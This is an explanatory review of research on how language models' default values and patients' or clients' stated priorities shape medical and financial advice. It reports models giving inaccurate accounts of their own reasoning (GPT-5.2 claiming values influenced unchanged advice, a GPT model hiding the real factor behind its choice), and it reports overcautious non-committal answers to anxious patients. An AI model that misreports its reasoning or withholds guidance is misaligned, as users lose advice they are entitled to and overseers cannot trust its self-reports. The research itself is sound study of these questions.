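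The researchers presented the scenarios either as multiple-choice questions or as conversations with a simulated user, and ranked the values that each model's answers supported. Models favoured helpfulness more in conversation than in multiple choice, so a ranking from one format may not hold in the other. Values such as honesty and helpfulness concern how an assistant should behave, so the study doesn't show whether a preference for growth over connection would shift similarly.

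Some defaults persist when the answer format is less restricted. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues let their models answer in free text from the start, and when they also removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of answers still recommended one of the two options. But the prompt still listed both options, which a patient's own question might not do. The best evidence about a model's default in conversation would come from asking it questions in users' own words and scoring both what it recommends and whether it first asks about the user's priorities.

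### Whom a default affects

A default shows what a model does when the user hasn't stated their values, but not whether it would ignore those values if the user stated them. Nor does a default wrong everyone who receives it, since it suits users who share the model's priorities, and users can replace it with their own priorities if the model asks first. But the models that Arunasalam and colleagues tested rarely asked. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did, occasionally, about how much to tip or which stocks interested the user.

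A model's default priorities matter most for users who don't state their own, many of whom won't realise their priorities are relevant. If a million people ask the same question without stating their priorities, and 30% of them don't share the model's default, the model steers 300,000 people in the same wrong direction. A thousand human advisers would also make mistakes, but their biases would differ and partly cancel out.

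Different chatbots might give different advice. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave 60 short dilemmas to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B. Pairs of models gave the same yes-or-no answer in 79% of comparisons, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance. Llama endorsed the proposed action 17% of the time, compared with 39% to 44% for the others.

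Chandak and colleagues likewise found no evidence that the 12 models were less diverse than the physicians they were compared with. But a patient who consults only one model doesn't benefit from diversity among models.

Defaults also change when a company updates its model. Arunasalam and colleagues found differences between versions within the GPT and Llama families, so these rankings may not hold for later versions. Chen and colleagues' growth-first result, for instance, comes from models that developers have since replaced.

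### Could a default be neutral?

Weighting every consideration equally can favour the wrong option for some users, and the result depends on how the considerations are listed. For the two treatments in the earlier example, equal weights on disease control and comfort would favour B for everyone, including the parent of young children for whom A is clearly better. If a programmer instead splits disease control into survival, symptoms, relapse and complications, with the same scores as before on each, but keeps comfort as a single item, five equal weights put 0.8 on disease control. A then wins by 0.70 to 0.66, although the treatments and the patient are the same.

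Declining to recommend anything isn't neutral either. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that inaction can favour one side, as when a country's neutrality in a war helps the stronger army. In personal advice, silence tends to favour whatever the person would have done anyway, so someone who is afraid to leave a bad job may stay in it.

Philosophers separate several meanings of neutrality that this debate can confuse. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and his view that neutrality of effect is impossible. A developer can sincerely aim to favour nobody's values, but any answer will still make some choices more likely than others. The paper also cites Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, which seems more useful for advice. A model that can't be perfectly neutral can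 still be much less partial than one that always recommends taking the promotion.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) accepts that an answer can hardly avoid taking some view, and proposes judging neutrality by whether people on both sides approve of the answer. This could work for a political question with two recognisable sides. Patients choosing between treatments don't divide into sides, but researchers could still ask people with different priorities whether the same answer helped them. The proposal covers only significant positions, because including every view would make answers far too long, so someone has to decide which views are significant.

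When a decision depends on the user's preferences, a conditional answer probably comes closest to neutrality. A model could explain which priorities favour each option, or ask the user about their priorities. It would still have to choose which considerations to include, but the user could see them and add others.

### Labels for the values in medical AI

Developers who can't remove a default could at least disclose it. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues, 2026) proposes "Values In the Model" labels for medical AI. A label might show whether a system leans towards aggressive or conservative treatment, puts autonomy ahead of preventing harm, or tries to save resources.

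*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* explains how value labels would work. Developers would disclose any viewpoint they built in, such as an instruction to maximise a hospital's income. Testers would fill in the rest of the label by running the system on a large library of cases in which values conflict. Patients, clinicians, insurers and others would answer the same cases, so a label could show, for example, that a system's advice matches most insurers' answers but not most patients'. The testers would need to refresh the library regularly, because developers might otherwise train new models on its cases.

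In one case, a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia refuses oral supplements. When asked whether to place a feeding tube against her will, 47% of clinicians stressed her autonomy and 53% stressed the duty to prevent imminent harm. Fourteen language models were also divided. A hospital choosing between the models could use a label describing each one's values to see how they differ, which their medical exam scores don't show.

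*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) provides early data for such labels, including how aggressively three models recommend treatment by default. But the rankings in the comparison with physicians were fragile, which suggests that a label such as "puts autonomy first" could depend on who scored the test cases. A label that reported how often a system sides with patients in specified types of case would be easier to check, but each new version of the system would need a new test.

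Labels are also much more useful to a hospital buying software than to someone typing a question at home, who may not read them or may have no other system to use. McDougall's value-flexible design, in which the ranking changes with the patient's values, would help that person more than disclosure alone.

Regulation in the United States has recently moved away from disclosure. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a federal rule for health-record software finalised on October 26, 2026. From January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, including who paid for it, what data it was trained on and its known risks. The new rule drops that requirement, so for now a values label would depend largely on developers choosing to provide one or hospitals insisting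 on it.

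## Does the advice change when a patient says what matters to them?

A default does little harm if a model drops it as soon as the user states a different priority. Researchers can check this with a matched-case test, in which they give the model copies of one case that differ only in what the patient says they value, and compare the advice. In a choice between treatments A and B, the patient might say in one copy that controlling the disease comes first, and in another that comfort does. Any difference in the advice beyond the ordinary variation between runs must then come from the patient's statement.

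### Thirteen versions of two cases

Basu ran a test of this kind in February 2026 on GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The two cases came from notes that pharmacists, care coordinators and community health workers had written about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case had a control version, in which the patient stated no preferences, and twelve versions that added a short statement from the patient. Each model was given every version once, for a total of 104 trials.

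The models acted as assistants to a physician. They made a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu predicted in advance how eight of the twelve statements should move this rating.

| Subject of the statement | Should lower the rating | Should raise the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality or length of life | Quality matters more | Wants to live as long as possible |
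| Risk | Wants the safest option | Will take more risk for a better outcome |
| Cost | Prefers cheaper options | Cost is no concern |
| Natural treatment | Wants to try non-drug approaches first | Prefers conventional medicine |

The other four statements were about autonomy (wanting to hear every option, or wanting the doctor to decide) and the burden of treatment (needing a simple plan, or being able to cope with a complex one). Basu made no prediction for these because they should affect the number of options or the complexity of the plan more than how aggressive the plan is.

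The study has four measures. A model's default value orientation is its average rating in the control versions. Its value sensitivity to a statement is the size of the change from the control, as a share of the scale's four-point range:

value sensitivity = |rating with the statement − rating without it| ÷ 4

Directional concordance is the share of the eight predictions that came true. The last measure, the acknowledgement rate, is the share of trials with a patient statement in which the model reported acknowledging the patient's values.

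| Model | Default rating | Mean value sensitivity | Mean shift in points | Directional concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.156 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 (0.75) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.177 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 (0.75) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.130 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 (0.625) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.274 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 (1.0) |

All four models acknowledged the patient's values in every trial where the patient stated any. Statements about risk and about quality or length of life changed the ratings most, and those about autonomy changed them least. GPT-5.2's default was 4.0 in the heart case but 3.0 in the cancer case, so a disclosure label would need a separate entry for each field of medicine.

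Basu describes the shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum, which seems to be an arithmetic error. A shift of 0.5 to 1.1 points on a four-point range is about 13% to 27% of the maximum, and dividing by four a second time gives 3% to 7%.

Even the corrected figures understate how responsive the models were, because no model could average a four-point shift. A default rating of d can fall by at most d − 1 points and rise by at most 5 − d, so a pair of opposite statements can shift it by at most four points in total. That is an average of two points per statement, or a sensitivity of 0.5. For the eight statements with a predicted direction, Basu's figures give averages of roughly 0.17 to 0.30, so the models moved about a third to three-fifths of the way to the ends of the scale.

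### How large a shift would have been right?

The model's advice shouldn't move all the way to the ends of the scale. A patient who says that quality of life matters more than length of life isn't asking for the most conservative treatment available. The same change in values can leave the right recommendation unchanged or reverse it, depending on where the patient started and how the options compare. In the example of treatments A and B, A is better for anyone who gives disease control more than three-quarters of the weight. If a patient's statement lowers that weight from 0.9 to 0.8, the right recommendation is still A, but if it lowers the weight from 0.8 to 0.7, the right recommendation becomes B.

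It also depends on whether the decision is preference-sensitive. Basu looked for preference-sensitive cases by searching the notes for words such as "options", "risk" and "goals". These words suggest someone discussed a choice, but they don't guarantee that the patient had two reasonable options. If the best advice for the chemotherapy patient was to find a primary care doctor, that advice should have stayed the same whatever the patient said about risk.

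The failed predictions are open to the same doubt. Seven failed across the four models, and in six of those the average rating didn't change. GPT-5.2's advice didn't become more aggressive when the patient said that cost was no concern, and Gemini 3 Pro's didn't become more aggressive when the patient preferred conventional medicine. Both may have been right, since a model that had already recommended the best conventional treatment had no reason to change it. Part of DeepSeek-R1's perfect score came from giving more aggressive advice to the patient who wasn't worried about cost.

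The other four ratings that didn't change came from Claude and Gemini, which both had a default of 2.0. For example, Gemini's rating stayed the same for the patient who put quality of life first. Gemini's original advice may already have been conservative enough for that patient, or Gemini may have ignored the patient's statement, but we can't tell which from the rating alone.

The ratings are also the models' judgements of their own advice, and Basu notes that nobody has checked them against those of clinicians. A model could replace an expensive drug with a cheap one and give the same rating, which would count as no response to a patient worried about cost. It could also change the rating without changing the recommendation. With two cases and one run of each version, one point in one case can decide whether a prediction comes true. Basu calls the work a pilot and plans a larger study with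 20 to 30 cases, repeated runs and a panel of clinicians.

The pilot gives reasonable evidence that these models adjust their advice to patients' stated values, usually in a sensible direction. It gives much weaker evidence that they adjust too little, or that one of the four adjusts better than another.

### Acknowledging a value and acting on it

Basu puts more weight on the contrast between the 100% acknowledgement rate and the modest shifts in the ratings. Basu worries that a physician will read that the model considered the patient's wishes and assume that the recommendation reflects them.

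The perfect acknowledgement rate is less informative than it looks, because Basu's prompt instructed the models to integrate any stated preferences explicitly into their reasoning, and the form they filled in had a true-or-false field for whether they had acknowledged the patient's values. In another field, they reported whether those values had influenced the recommendation. Three models always answered yes, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 95% of trials. GPT-5.2 answered yes even when the patient said cost was no concern, although its rating stayed the same in both cases. The wording of its advice may have changed, or the answer may have been false.

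There are other reasons to distrust a model's account of what influenced it. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes a test in which a GPT model chose between potential partners. When the researchers changed the person choosing from a man to a woman, the model prioritized financial success instead of looks. Its explanation discussed the partners' qualities but never mentioned gender, the only thing they had changed.

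*Unlikely Storyteller* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps an adviser must take for a preference to affect advice: recognise that the person has expressed a preference, see that it matters to the decision, and modify the advice. An adviser can manage the first step and fail at the others while still sounding attentive.

Their study compared doctors' replies from 1,000 written consultations on a Chinese medical website, dated 2016 to 2020, with GPT-o3-mini's replies to the same patients. The model answered once without special instructions and once with a short prompt that asked for storytelling, empathy, personalisation and clear explanations. A language model labelled all the replies, and a human expert then reviewed and corrected the labels.

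Doctors took the patient's preferences into account in 15.0% of their replies. The model did so in 20.6% of its replies without the special prompt and 54.2% with it. The confidence intervals for the doctors (12.8% to 17.2%) and the unprompted model (18.1% to 23.1%) don't overlap, but the difference between their rates is small compared with the effect of the prompt. Prompted replies more often presented options conditionally, with phrases such as "if you prefer".

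These percentages don't show that the prompted model gave advice that suited patients better. They cover every consultation, including any in which the patient expressed no preference, so 100% may not be the right target. The doctors were also writing brief answers on a busy website, while the model was under no such time pressure. And the labels describe only what a reply says. On a related measure, whether a reply was organised around the patient's own experience, the unprompted model scored 100% and the doctors 49.9%, but Wang and colleagues attribute the model's score to a routine of polite acknowledgement, a generic reference to daily life and a recommendation.

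*An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* reports a similar gap in a small evaluation of a program that helps patients with childhood arthritis prepare for appointments. Rheumatologists rated most of its outputs acceptable at acknowledging what patients had told it, but agreement on which treatment to recommend was low. Some of that disagreement may be legitimate, since the specialists' own ratings varied too.

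### Can a better prompt close the gap?

If models acknowledge values but don't act on them enough, telling them to think harder about values might help. Basu tried six changes to the prompt on GPT-5.2, using only the heart case.

| Change to the prompt | Mean value sensitivity | Directional concordance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values and explain how each affected the decision | 0.146 | 4 of 8 |
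| Score every option against several criteria | 0.229 | 5 of 8 |
| Explain what the advice would be for a patient with the opposite values | 0.229 | 4 of 8 |
| Give examples of how values should change advice | 0.229 | 4 of 8 |
| Have a second prompt review the ethics of the advice | 0.167 | 4 of 8 |
| Report the model's own default priorities first | 0.229 | 5 of 8 |

The two best results amount to one more successful prediction out of eight. None of the changes to the prompt had a statistically significant effect, but each changed at most five of the 13 ratings, too few for a significant result even if they had all moved in the same direction. The ethics review couldn't have improved the advice, because Basu recorded the reviewer's comments but didn't let the model revise its advice.

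GPT-5.2's concordance didn't improve even with examples that spelled out almost exactly what to do, including recommending less aggressive care for patients who put quality of life first. The model might have failed to follow the instructions, or the case might have left little room for different advice.

Listing the patient's values slightly reduced sensitivity. This was one run on one case, so the reduction may be due to chance, but a much larger study also casts doubt on whether reasoning explicitly about values carries over into advice. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, collected 4,941 requests for advice and asked GPT-4o which of ten Schwartz values it would encourage in each. The model then advised the user, either directly or after four steps of written reasoning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match between the values it had said it would encourage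 and the values in its advice was 0.45 when it answered directly and 0.42 when it reasoned first. Random answers would score about 0.30.

Reasoning also reduced the match for two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but improved it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash. Values such as achievement, power and stimulation often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice. Correcting the finished answer worked better than correcting the reasoning.

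This study looks at the model's own values, so it doesn't directly show what happens to a patient's values. Dropping a value also isn't always a failure, since a good adviser may consider someone's career and conclude that their health matters more this time. But Rakshit and colleagues found that a model can reason about a value at length and still leave it out of the advice. This weakens Basu's suggestion that DeepSeek-R1 might have responded most to patients because it reasons at length before it answers.

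### Advice that changes for the wrong reasons

High sensitivity isn't good in itself, because advice can also change in response to details that shouldn't affect it, such as whether the question says "I" or "the patient". A change is legitimate when it responds to something that affects which option is better for the person, such as a fact about their health or a value they hold.

*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) studies both kinds of change in a finely balanced decision, whether to treat an unruptured brain aneurysm. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, which may burst or may never cause trouble. Doctors can watch it or treat it, but treatment has its own dangers. They treat it either by clipping, which requires open surgery, or by coiling, which they do from inside the blood vessel. The study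 used the cases of 67 patients from an Australian hospital service, where a panel of specialists had recommended watching 49 and treating 18.

They gave each case to ChatGPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro in four versions with the same clinical facts. The first was a clinician's description in the third person, and the second was the patient's account in the first person. The third added a sentence to the patient's account expressing anxiety about having treatment, and the fourth added one expressing anxiety about leaving the aneurysm alone. The researchers ran every version five times and took the most common recommendation.

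When a model gave a definite recommendation for both versions of a case, the recommendation stayed the same in 78% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the comparison. But switching to the patient's voice changed some advice on its own. Gemini withdrew its recommendation to treat in seven cases and never added one. Recommendations for clipping fell from 17 to 5 with Gemini and from 17 to 8 with ChatGPT, mostly because the models switched to coiling or watching.

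This change is illegitimate, because whether an artery needs surgery doesn't depend on who is typing. But it didn't make the advice worse by the panel's standard. Across the three models, 20 recommendations moved into line with the panel and 18 moved away from it. Gemini recommended treatment significantly more often than the panel when it read the clinician's description, but not when it read the patient's account. An illegitimate influence can improve advice by luck, which is one reason to test what changes the advice as well as how good the advice is.

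Anxiety is harder to classify. Someone who dreads surgery may have a settled aversion to risk, and someone who can't stop thinking about the aneurysm could find years of monitoring it a burden. Advice should take account of both. But the fear might also rest on a mistaken idea of the odds, or pass once the person has talked to a surgeon. An adviser can't tell which is true just from hearing that the patient is anxious, so a good one would ask.

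The models responded differently when the patient was anxious about treatment. Claude moved from a definite recommendation to treat to a non-committal answer in ten cases, and never in the opposite direction. Narayan and colleagues criticise this as excessive caution that leaves frightened patients without guidance. That criticism is fair when a model refuses to answer, but their non-committal category also included explicitly mixed recommendations. Claude might therefore have been marked down for explaining which priorities favoured treatment and which favoured watching, although such advice would suit a patient whose fear is ambiguous.

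ChatGPT recommended coiling in 28 cases when the patient was anxious about leaving the aneurysm alone, and in 21 when the patient expressed no anxiety. Gemini's recommendations hardly changed, but its tone did. It opened with empathy in 85% of its replies to patients anxious about leaving the aneurysm alone, and it used more words expressing confidence than any other model in response to either kind of anxiety. Such a reply could strongly persuade a frightened person, whether or not the advice suits them.

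Narayan and colleagues conclude that anxiety moved the advice away from expert consensus more often than towards it, by 18 cases to 10. This is weak evidence of harm, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time if each change were equally likely to go either way. The consensus is also a doubtful standard here, because the researchers added the anxious sentences themselves and the expert panel never considered them. Advice that rightly took account of a patient's fear could therefore count as a move away from consensus.

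Gender and writing style are clearer examples of details that shouldn't change the advice. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) rewrote medical questions to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the patient sound hesitant or excitable. They excluded conditions where gender matters medically. Four models, including GPT-4, then decided whether each patient should manage at home, see a clinician or have tests. The rewriting changed the models' decisions more than it changed medical students' decisions. The models are now old. A hesitant tone could reasonably make an adviser less sure of the symptoms, but a swapped gender shouldn't have mattered in these cases.

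### When a real preference has the wrong effect

A model can also apply something the user actually said too widely. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety. The models had a few saved facts about the user and, in some runs, a saved note that the user preferred short, simple answers. Two other models judged whether each reply contained the information the user needed to decide safely.

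The note made every model leave out more of this information. The share of answers missing at least one critical item rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 7% to 23% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Short answers can still be safe. Asked where to put a generator, Gemini fitted the warning to keep it at a distance into 23 words.

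Twenty of the decisions depended on the user's own priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. The models almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off when the note was absent, but with the note, Gemini did so in 38% of answers and DeepSeek in 33%. One answer told a parent of two young children to take the train to Edinburgh instead of flying, partly because of their carbon footprint, although the user had asked for brevity and hadn't mentioned the environment.

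Shortening the answer was a legitimate response to this preference, but choosing for the user was not. Cahyono had some success separating the two by having the model first list one to three points that the user must know, based only on the question and the facts, and then take the user's profile into account. With a user who was anxious, liked short answers and had asked the model to keep things simple, the share of answers that chose for the user fell from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek and from 40% to zero for Claude Haiku. In four of the five models, the remedy also restored more of the missing information than a one-line instruction not to leave out anything important.

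A model can't make a recommendation in quite the same way, because the recommendation has to depend on the user's values. But it could select the facts the user needs before reading the profile, and then use the profile to decide what to recommend.

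## Does financial advice take in the whole of a client's situation?

Basu's test measured whether advice changes when a patient's stated values change. But advice can follow one statement and neglect everything else about the person. Suppose two 40-year-olds each have $50,000 to invest, and both say they are happy to take big risks. One is saving for retirement and won't need the money for 25 years. The other plans to buy a house with it in 18 months. An adviser who considered only what they said about risk would give them the same portfolio. If shares then fell by 30%, the retirement saver could wait for them to recover, but the house buyer might no longer be able to afford the house.

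### Willingness and capacity

Regulators expect human advisers to do better than this. In the United States, *2111. Suitability*, a rule from FINRA, the body that oversees stockbrokers, requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer. It lists nine things to consider: age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs (how soon the customer will want cash) and risk tolerance. FINRA notes that the rule doesn't apply where Regulation Best Interest does.

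FCNB (2026), the financial regulator in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, explains how risk tolerance fits with the rest. A client's risk profile combines their willingness to accept risk with their capacity to bear a loss. Capacity depends on income, assets, debts, liquidity needs and age, and on how much of the client's total investments is at stake. The profile should reflect the lower of the two:

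acceptable risk = the lower of willingness and capacity

On a scale from 1 to 4, the house buyer might have a willingness of 4 but a capacity of 1, so the acceptable level of risk is 1. It is also 1 for a nervous millionaire with a willingness of 1 and a capacity of 4. Capacity can therefore lower the risk an adviser recommends, but never raise it above what the client is comfortable with.

If the acceptable level of risk is too low for the return a client wants, FCNB says the adviser should explain the alternatives, such as saving more, spending less or retiring later. The adviser still has to judge how much weight to give each factor in a particular case, and FCNB says several recommendations may be equally suitable.

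Human advisers have often neglected clients' capacity for loss too. In *Assessing suitability* (2011), the Financial Services Authority told British firms to consider whether a loss would materially harm the customer's standard of living. According to a summary by the consultancy Comsure, the regulator had found that most advisers considered customers' attitude to risk but didn't take proper account of their capacity for loss.

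RPC's *What is suitability?* objects that testing capacity may encourage paternalism, because it seems to stop customers from taking risks they have chosen. This objection has less force against the Canadian guidance, which mainly limits what an adviser may recommend, than it would against a ban on risky investments. If a client insists on an unsuitable investment, the adviser must advise against it and may refuse the order, but the client can still invest without the adviser's help.

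### Working out a model's rule from its advice

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether language models use a client's whole profile. They looked for what they call heuristic collapse, in which a decision that should depend on many factors depends on only one or two.

Ross and Lo began by generating 1,000 synthetic clients, varying their age, income, savings, debts, dependants, risk tolerance, time horizon and other traits. Many of these traits go together in real people. Older people tend to have more savings, for example, so if a model gave them safer portfolios, it would be hard to tell whether age or savings was responsible. To avoid this, they used Latin hypercube sampling, which covers each trait's range evenly while keeping the traits almost unrelated. No correlation between the main numerical traits was above 0.07.

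Ross and Lo then told GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 to act as experienced financial advisers. For each client, the model chose from 20 products, ranging from savings accounts to cryptocurrency, decided what percentage to put in each, and explained its choices. They grouped the products into seven asset classes, such as equities (mostly shares and share funds) and fixed income (bonds).

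Next, Ross and Lo fitted a surrogate model, a simpler model that predicts the advice from the client's traits. For each asset class they tried a ridge regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each trait, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They kept whichever made better predictions for clients it hadn't been fitted on. For equities, the surrogate predicted 88% of the variation in how much GPT-4o recommended. A surrogate that predicts poorly reveals little about how the language model arrives at its advice, and they warn against relying on one.

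The surrogate also gives each trait an importance score. Dividing each score by the total gives the trait's share, s, and squaring and adding the shares gives the concentration:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k²

Shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.655, while four equal shares of 0.25 give 0.25. The maximum is 1, when a single trait has all the importance.

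### Which traits mattered

The table shows the most important trait, and its share, in four of the seven asset classes.

| Model | Equities | Fixed income | Cash and savings | Tax-advantaged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Risk tolerance, 88.2% | Risk tolerance, 74.4% | Risk tolerance, 82.4% | Education goal, 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Risk tolerance, 68.9% | Risk tolerance, 57.6% | Risk tolerance, 36.5% | Education goal, 44.7% |
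| GPT-5.4 Mini | Risk tolerance, 53.5% | Risk tolerance, 38.9% | Risk tolerance, 22.9% | Education goal, 70.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Risk tolerance, 55.3% | Risk tolerance, 51.9% | Liquid assets, 29.8% | Education goal, 72.5% |

In Ross and Lo's detailed results, self-reported risk tolerance had 57% or more of the predictive weight only in GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano, and in only three asset classes for each. They summarise this more broadly than the results support, as 57% to 88% across most models. GPT-5.4 spread the weight more widely, with age and time horizon counting for more than in the other models.

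The last column shows that high concentration can be a sign of good advice. The products on offer included a college savings plan, and whether a client should get one depends largely on whether they are saving for someone's education. GPT-4o's concentration was almost as high for tax-advantaged accounts (0.70) as for equities (0.78), but only the equities figure is worrying.

### What web search changed

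Ross and Lo repeated the test with web search, requiring the models to look up interest rates, market performance and economic conditions. They made searching mandatory because the models almost never searched when it was optional.

With search, all four models produced more diversified portfolios, though GPT-5.4's improved only slightly, and three of the four gave different clients more similar portfolios. To compare two portfolios, Ross and Lo took the smaller of the two percentages for each product, added these up, and divided by the sum of the larger ones. If one client has 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, and another has the reverse, their similarity is (40 + 40) ÷ (60 + 60), or 0.67. Average similarity rose from 0.33 to 0.42 for GPT-5.4 Nano, from 0.38 to 0.42 for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 0.36 to 0.43 for GPT-5.4. Ross and Lo suggest that search led these models to recommend more of the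 same current products.

GPT-4o's similarity stayed at 0.26, the lowest of the four, although its advice depended most on risk tolerance. A model can evidently give clients very different portfolios based on one trait, so variety alone doesn't show that it has considered their whole situation.

Search reduced GPT-4o's dependence on risk tolerance. The trait's share fell from 82% to 42% for cash, but only from 88% to 81% for equities. Ross and Lo write that concentration for equities rose by 16%, but this must be a slip, because concentration would be at most 0.69 even if one other trait had all of the remaining 19%, down from the original 0.78. Search also made GPT-4o's advice harder to predict from the profile for most asset classes. Ross and Lo think the model was using a broader set of traits, but some of the change may be noise unrelated to the client.

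Two other language models compared each model's explanations with and without search. They mostly preferred GPT-4o's explanations without search, and found that search improved those of GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini only in some respects. Search improved GPT-5.4's explanations more consistently, and they dealt more explicitly with clients' debts, taxes and need for cash. But risk tolerance's share for GPT-5.4's equities fell only from 55% to 51%. GPT-5.4 mentioned clients' debts more readily than it let them affect its recommendations, as models in Basu's pilot did with patients' values.

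### How much weight should risk tolerance have?

Risk tolerance may deserve more weight than any other trait. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014), in *Retail Financial Advice*, point out that in the classic theory of investing, differences in risk aversion explain all the differences in how much people should hold in risky assets. The best-known version is the economist Robert Merton's formula:

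share in equities = extra return expected over a safe asset ÷ (risk aversion × variance of returns)

If equities are expected to return 6 percentage points more than a safe asset, with a variance of 0.04, someone with a risk aversion of 3 should hold 50% in equities, and someone with a risk aversion of 6 should hold 25%. The formula that gives these percentages doesn't include age or income. Richer theories do, and under most of them, older people and those with less certain wages should hold a smaller share in equities.

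An adviser who followed the Canadian rule perfectly would still rely heavily on risk tolerance. Suppose clients vary as much in willingness as in capacity, and capacity depends equally on five traits. Willingness would then have half the weight and each trait a tenth, for a concentration of 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.30. GPT-5.4's 55% for equities is close to that half, so it is weak evidence that the advice neglects the rest of the client's situation. GPT-4o's 88% is much harder to reconcile with the rule.

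The measured importance of a client characteristic also depends on which clients a tester invents. For example, an adviser might add 20 percentage points of equities for each step up a four-level scale of risk tolerance, and subtract half a point for each year of age. If clients are spread evenly over all four levels and over ages 25 to 75, risk tolerance accounts for about 91% of the variation in the advice. If they are split evenly between the two middle levels instead, it accounts for about 66%, although the adviser's rule is the same.

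The two kinds of surrogate don't measure importance in the same way either. A random forest's scores roughly follow the share of variation that each trait causes, which depends on the square of the trait's effect, while a ridge regression's scores follow the size of the effect itself. For the imaginary adviser with evenly spread clients, the regression would give risk tolerance a score of about 76% instead of 91%. Some of the differences between models in the table could therefore come from which surrogate fit better.

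Keeping the traits unrelated also has a drawback, because the test can include very rare kinds of client, such as a 75-year-old investing for more than 30 years, and it gives them as much weight as any others. Ross and Lo recommend repeating the test with profiles drawn from real household data.

### Finding a fault without knowing the right answer

Ross and Lo argue that a correct rule for choosing a portfolio can't depend almost entirely on one trait of the client. They don't claim to know the correct portfolio for any client, since reasonable advisers disagree and the best choice depends on contested assumptions about future returns. But even without knowing the ideal portfolio for the retirement saver or the house buyer, we can see that if both receive one made up mostly of shares, the house buyer has received bad advice.

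This argument is strongest against a model that ignores capacity altogether. A share of 88%, averaged over 1,000 clients, is more ambiguous, because the model might follow willingness for most clients but override it in the few cases where a loss would be disastrous.

Clients whose willingness to take risk conflicts with their capacity for it would provide a more direct test. Ross and Lo spread both risk tolerance and time horizon evenly over four levels, so about 125 of their clients should be in the upper half for risk tolerance but have only one to five years to invest. If a model gave these clients as many equities as equally willing clients with decades to invest, it would be neglecting capacity where it matters most. A matched-case test could go further by changing only the client's time horizon.

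### Are human advisers any better?

Foerster and colleagues examined data on more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and their 800,000 clients. The least risk-tolerant clients held 40% of their portfolios in risky assets on average, and the most risk-tolerant held 80%. Age mattered less, as the share in risky assets peaked at 75% before age 40 and fell by only 5 to 10 percentage points as retirement approached.

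But the recorded client traits together explained just 13% of the variation in how much risk clients took. Adding which adviser they had raised this to 32%, and the best predictor of a client's risk was how much risk the adviser took personally. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 88% for GPT-4o's equities, because the Canadian clients were real people who differed in many unrecorded ways. Still, clients with different advisers could have quite different portfolios for reasons unrelated to their own needs.

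Professionals seem to consider more of a client's situation when researchers remove sales incentives and present clients on paper. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) asked 424 German advisers what share each of five invented clients should invest in risky assets. When asked which traits they considered applicable, 75% ticked age, 71% income and 69% risk tolerance. Ticking a trait doesn't prove that an adviser used it, but the recommended share also rose with income and wealth and fell with debt and age, broadly as theory predicts. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 comparison by Rumpf and others, which found that language models were far more sensitive to risk preferences than people were. This supports Ross and Lo's main finding.

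In *Financial advice behavior*, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) had 190 private-bank advisers and versions of ChatGPT and Gemini choose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional clients. The models' choices were safer on average and covered a narrower range. The published version of the study covers nine models, and King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports that most configurations responded less than the human advisers did to differences in clients' circumstances.

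On the study's estimates, £100,000 invested on the most cautious model's advice would grow to about £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 on the average human recommendation. A 1% annual fee for the human adviser would remove nearly all of that difference. King's Business School warns against mistaking caution for suitability, and a portfolio can be too safe for the retirement saver. It also warns against treating AI advice as a single product, which makes sense because Cho and colleagues found that models differ in their default attitudes to risk.

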